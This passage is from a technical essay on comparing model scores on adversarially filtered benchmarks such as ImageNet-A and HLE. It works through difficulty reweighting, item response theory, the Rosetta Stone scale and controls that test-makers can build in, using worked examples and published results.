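On HLE, filtering against a panel of models removed most of the advantage that models from the same period that weren't on the panel would otherwise have had. The best evidence is that DeepSeek-R1 and o1 nearly tied and Grok 2's score was ordinary. When Ovcharov filtered exam questions against a single model in 2026, that model lost about 6 points more than others of similar ability. Comparable models on HLE don't differ by that much, but their scores are so close to zero that there is little room for a gap. MMLU-Pro also shows no advantage for a comparable model outside its panel, and its scores are high enough that a gap of several points would be visible.

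It is much less clear that using a panel slowed later models' progress. HLE's top score rose from 8% to about 38% in 13 months, excluding o3-mini's text-only result. Scores on ImageNet-A and HellaSwag had risen faster. But HLE requires graduate-level knowledge that few people have, whereas ImageNet-A requires naming an object that most people recognise. Questions like HLE's would probably have stayed hard for a while even if a single strong model had done the filtering.

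To separate the panel's effect from the difficulty of the questions, researchers would also need the rejected questions. HLE's contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, most of which failed to stump the panel. Researchers could filter all the submitted questions separately with o1 alone and with the whole panel, then test the same later models on both resulting sets and on a random sample of all submissions.

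## How can scores on a filtered test be compared across generations?

If test-makers kept the examples their filter rejected, researchers could easily compare generations by running old and new models on a random sample of the whole pool. Few test-makers publish such a sample, so researchers have tried to correct the scores by adjusting for how hard each example is. These corrections work when the filter only made the test harder, but not when it also selected for one model's mistakes, as ImageNet-A's filter did.

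### Accuracy at each level of difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, break a test's average score down by difficulty. Let $p(i)$ be the share of the test that example $i$ makes up, and $r(i)$ the model's chance of getting it right. Grouping the examples by difficulty level $h$ gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_i p(i)\,r(i)=\sum_h p(h)\sum_i p(i\mid h)\,r(i)=\sum_h p(h)\,\text{acc}(h).$$

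Here $p(h)$ is the share of the test at level $h$, $p(i\mid h)$ is example $i$'s share of that level, and $\text{acc}(h)$ is the model's accuracy at that level. If a filter changes $p(h)$ but not $p(i\mid h)$, the model's accuracy at each level is the same on the filtered test as on the pool. Researchers can then recover the model's accuracy on the pool by weighting the accuracies from the filtered test by the pool's shares.

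Here is a hypothetical case with three levels.

| Difficulty | Pictures in the pool | Pictures in the harder test | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 20 | 95% |
| Medium | 300 | 80 | 80% |
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 40% |

The model gets 123 of the 200 test pictures right, or 61.5%. Weighting the same accuracies by the pool's proportions gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%, the model's true accuracy on the pool.

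Mehrbakhsh and his co-authors tried this on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (objects), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured an image's difficulty by the average error of many earlier classifiers, then built a harder version of each set. Half of each harder set was a random sample of the original images, and the other half came from the hardest of the remaining ones. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler one on each harder set, tested them on held-out images from that set, and estimated their accuracy on the original images. Then they measured that accuracy directly.

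| Data and network | Score on the harder set | Estimate for the original images | Measured on the original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, simpler | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| MNIST, simpler | 70.9% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler, hard images balanced by class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

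Without class balancing, all the estimates were within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy. A convolutional network trained and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored 77.1%, so without the correction, training on harder images would appear to lower accuracy by 8 points. On the same original images, the networks trained on ordinary and harder images scored less than half a point apart.

The method failed for the version in the last row, where the estimate was almost 4 points too high. For that version, the team took equal numbers of hard images from each class. Hard images in Fashion-MNIST are spread unevenly over the classes, so balancing them changed which images appeared at a given difficulty.

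### Why reweighting can't rescue the filter model

Suppose the filter keeps every picture in the hypothetical pool that one model gets wrong. If that model has the accuracies in the first table, it fails on 30 easy, 60 medium and 60 hard pictures. Its accuracy on these 150 pictures is zero at every level, so no weighting of the levels can produce 85%.

For a second model with the same accuracies, the result depends on how its mistakes relate to the filter model's. If they are independent within each level, the second model still scores 95%, 80% and 40% on the kept pictures, and reweighting correctly gives 85%. If it is a close relative and gets only half as many of the kept pictures right, reweighting gives 42.5%. Reweighting can therefore correct the scores of models whose mistakes are independent of the filter model's at a given difficulty. It can also make an unfair comparison worse, since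 the unrelated model's lead over the equally accurate filter model grows from 67 points to 85.

Very different models may make independent mistakes once image difficulty is accounted for. On ImageNet images of medium difficulty, Meding and colleagues found little agreement beyond chance between many pairs of networks. Much of the overlap in their mistakes therefore comes from difficulty, which reweighting can correct for.

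The method also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tested model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, scores each question by the share of models, excluding the tested one, that answer it correctly. With four models in total, this gives only four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For a filtered test, it would make sense to exclude the filter model too. People could also judge difficulty. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, one that networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, and people picked the easier one 81% of the time. Pictures of middling difficulty would presumably be harder to judge.

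Noise in the difficulty scores causes a further bias, the one that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2. In their simplified model of matching new pictures to old ones, $n$ annotators vote on each picture, and the matched set is a blend of the intended pictures and unselected ones from the pool. The intended share is

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the pool's true values are spread. If both are 2, ten votes give a set that is 71% as intended, and forty give 91%. Models can stand in for annotators, but ten models that make similar mistakes are worth fewer than ten independent votes.

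### Could reweighting work on ImageNet-A?

ImageNet-A does not meet the method's main assumption. Mehrbakhsh and his co-authors chose hard images by the average error of many classifiers and picked half of each set at random, which kept the other difficulty levels represented. ImageNet-A has no random half, so it has few easy pictures, if any, and the rest were included because two particular networks failed on them. Balancing the classes alone caused an error of almost 4 points on Fashion-MNIST, and ImageNet-A's cap on repeated confusions and its selection by hand probably changed the mix of images more than class balancing did.

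Researchers would also need to know how difficulty was distributed in the original pool, but Hendrycks and colleagues published counts only for dragonflies. Ordinary ImageNet is a poor substitute for that pool. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's features. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, but about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them.

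Reweighting might still help compare two modern encoders on ImageNet-A, since neither is much like a ResNet-50, but it can't make ResNet-50's score comparable with theirs.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. It can compare students who sat different exams, as long as enough students or questions link the exams. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied it to language models with the formula

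$$P(\text{right})=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(d-s)}}.$$

This is the chance that a model with ability $s$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $d$, and $g$ is the chance that a very weak model guesses the answer correctly. The question's discrimination, $k$, determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. On a question with four options and a guessing chance of 25%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

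When every model has taken the same test, the method ranks them much as accuracy does. In *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) fitted several versions of it to the ImageNet results of 91 classifiers. The rankings by estimated ability and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 or more. A fit to ImageNet-A alone would likewise put ResNet-50 at the bottom.

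Vania and colleagues tested 18 models, each at five stages of training, on 29 language test sets to find out which sets could still separate strong models. For each question, they took the curve relating a model's ability to its chance of answering correctly, and measured its slope at the ability of their best model, ALBERT-XXL. A steep slope means that a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to answer correctly.

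| Test set | RoBERTa-Large's score | What the fit showed |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.7% | Largely saturated |
| MNLI | 89.7% | Largely saturated |
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | Among the three best sets for separating strong models |
| WinoGrande | 77.3% | Mostly hard questions, for all the models |
| Adversarial NLI | 50.8% | Many hard questions |

The two unfiltered sets had the least room left to measure improvement. But the hardest adversarial set wasn't the most useful, and Vania and colleagues note that sets with many hard questions don't always separate strong models from weak ones. A question that nearly every model fails can't be used to rank them. The forecast for HellaSwag held for about two years, until GPT-4 matched human performance on it.

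However, these difficulty estimates aren't independent of the filters. Of the 18 models, 14 were RoBERTas, including 12 small ones trained on limited text. RoBERTa was also the filter model for WinoGrande and for two of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. If some of those questions are hard only for RoBERTas, the estimates will overstate how hard they are for other models. When Vania and colleagues refitted the curves without the four strongest types of model, the results for the test sets barely changed (a correlation of 0.955), but the refit still included the small RoBERTas.

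### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put whole benchmarks on one scale instead of single questions. Their data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI. Few of the models took all the tests, but each took at least four, and these overlaps link old models to new ones. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

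$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. WinoGrande fixes the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula then predicts 83% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, and OpenAI had reported 87.5%.

This lets researchers follow progress long after any one test has saturated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests recognising places from pictures.

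The method doesn't remove the effect of a filter. If two models have the same capability, the formula predicts the same score for both on every benchmark. If one of them was the filter model and scores 0% while the other scores 30%, the difference appears in the fit as error or as a gap between their estimated capabilities. One unfair test has little effect on the estimate for a model with scores on 20 benchmarks, but it could matter for a model with only four. Because the data are average scores, the fit also can't show which questions caused the difference.

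The difficulty of a newly filtered test is also hard to estimate, because a strict filter is designed to produce scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which all models still score this low, since it is hard to tell from such scores where the curve will start to rise.

### What a single scale leaves out

Both methods assume that a more able model is at least as likely as a less able one to get any given question right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that this assumption remains even when questions differ in discrimination. The fit can therefore only count it as noise when one model fails a question that an equally able model reliably gets right.

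This is often a good enough description of an ordinary test. *Zipbench* (2026) examined 20 language models on each of four benchmarks and found that stronger models solved nearly everything that weaker ones did, apart from noise. But filtering makes the exceptions a larger share of the test. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the pictures that only the second model got right made up 6% of the pool and 30% of the filtered set.

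In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) looked for pictures that a network is more likely to get wrong as its overall accuracy improves. From a larger collection, they took pictures that a fine-tuned CLIP classified correctly, which was meant to exclude bad labels, and kept the 1,000 on which ResNet-18s got worse most clearly during training. As the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on these pictures fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121 showed the same decline, but networks first trained on ImageNet or on captioned web pictures improved on both sets, so no single difficulty score for these pictures can fit both groups of networks.

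One remedy is to add a term for the match between model and question. *LSIRM*, the method in the 2026 paper, gives each model and each question a position in a shared space, so a question can suit one model better than another with the same overall performance. Another remedy is to look for differential item functioning, where two groups of equal ability perform differently on the same question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares groups only within each band. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare families of models on MMLU. According to the audit, finding such a difference doesn't show what caused it.

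Neither remedy works on a filtered set alone, because researchers would need to estimate ability from unfiltered pictures. If they estimated it from ImageNet-A, a model's advantage from not being the filter model would count as ability, and the comparison within bands would hide that advantage.

### Controls that test-makers can build in

The simplest control is to publish a random sample of the pool, with labels checked the same way as the finished test's. A sample of 1,000 pictures would give each model's accuracy on the pool to within about 3 percentage points. The people checking the labels shouldn't know which pictures survived the filter, or they may judge the two groups differently.

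Even the number of pictures left after each filtering stage helps when comparing scores. About 11% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures passed ImageNet-A's basic filter. A model that went from getting none of these right to getting all of them right would gain 100 points on the filtered pictures but only about 11 points on the full download.

Test-makers can also report two reference scores, one from a retrained copy of the filter model and one from a different kind of model that is equally accurate. They should use the random sample to check that the two models are equally accurate, because networks trained on ImageNet pictures have an advantage on the ordinary ImageNet test.

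Test-makers can compare two models fairly by filtering the same pool against each one and merging the results, counting shared pictures once. The merged set leaves out only the pictures that both models get right, so the gap between them, counted in pictures, is the same as on the whole pool. In the earlier example, the merged set for models A and C has 220 pictures. C gets 120 right and A gets 20, so C leads by 100 pictures, as it did on the full 1,000. The merged set is still a filtered test for any other model.

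Leaving the filter model out of the ranking has no downside, and NaturalBench does this. But the filtering also lowers the scores of related models, which stay in the ranking. On ImageNet-A, a ranking without ResNet-50 would still include ResNet-101 at 2.7%.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-base

DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, scores 28.2% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-50 scores zero. The table lists what the controls for this comparison would require.

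| Measurement | Published result |
|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A | 2.17% |
| A DeiT as accurate as ResNet-50, on ImageNet-A | Missing, probably between 7% and 19% |
| ResNet-50 on pictures filtered against DeiT-base | Missing |
| Both networks on a random sample of the pool | Missing |
| Share of the pool that passed the basic filter | 11% for dragonflies, missing for the other 199 classes |

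The retrained copy rules out luck in one training run as the main explanation. A DeiT as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet would probably score between 7.25% and 19.0% on ImageNet-A, the scores of the less accurate DeiT-tiny and the more accurate DeiT-small. By that estimate, DeiT-base scores 9 to 21 points higher than such a model. Part of DeiT's advantage may come from its training recipe, which includes Mixup and CutMix. Hendrycks and colleagues raised ResNet-50's score to 6.6% with Mixup and to 7.3% with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, so a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's full recipe would be a useful extra reference.

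ResNet-50's score on the images DeiT-base gets wrong would show how much of DeiT-base's lead is a real difference in accuracy. If that score were zero, DeiT-base would make about 72% as many errors on the pool as ResNet-50. If it were 28%, the two networks would be equally accurate on the pool. As with CLIP, ImageNet-A's extra selection steps make this calculation rough, so the random sample would be better evidence. Even if the original downloads no longer exist, researchers could draw a new sample for the same 200 classes from iNaturalist and Flickr, check the labels, and run both networks on it.
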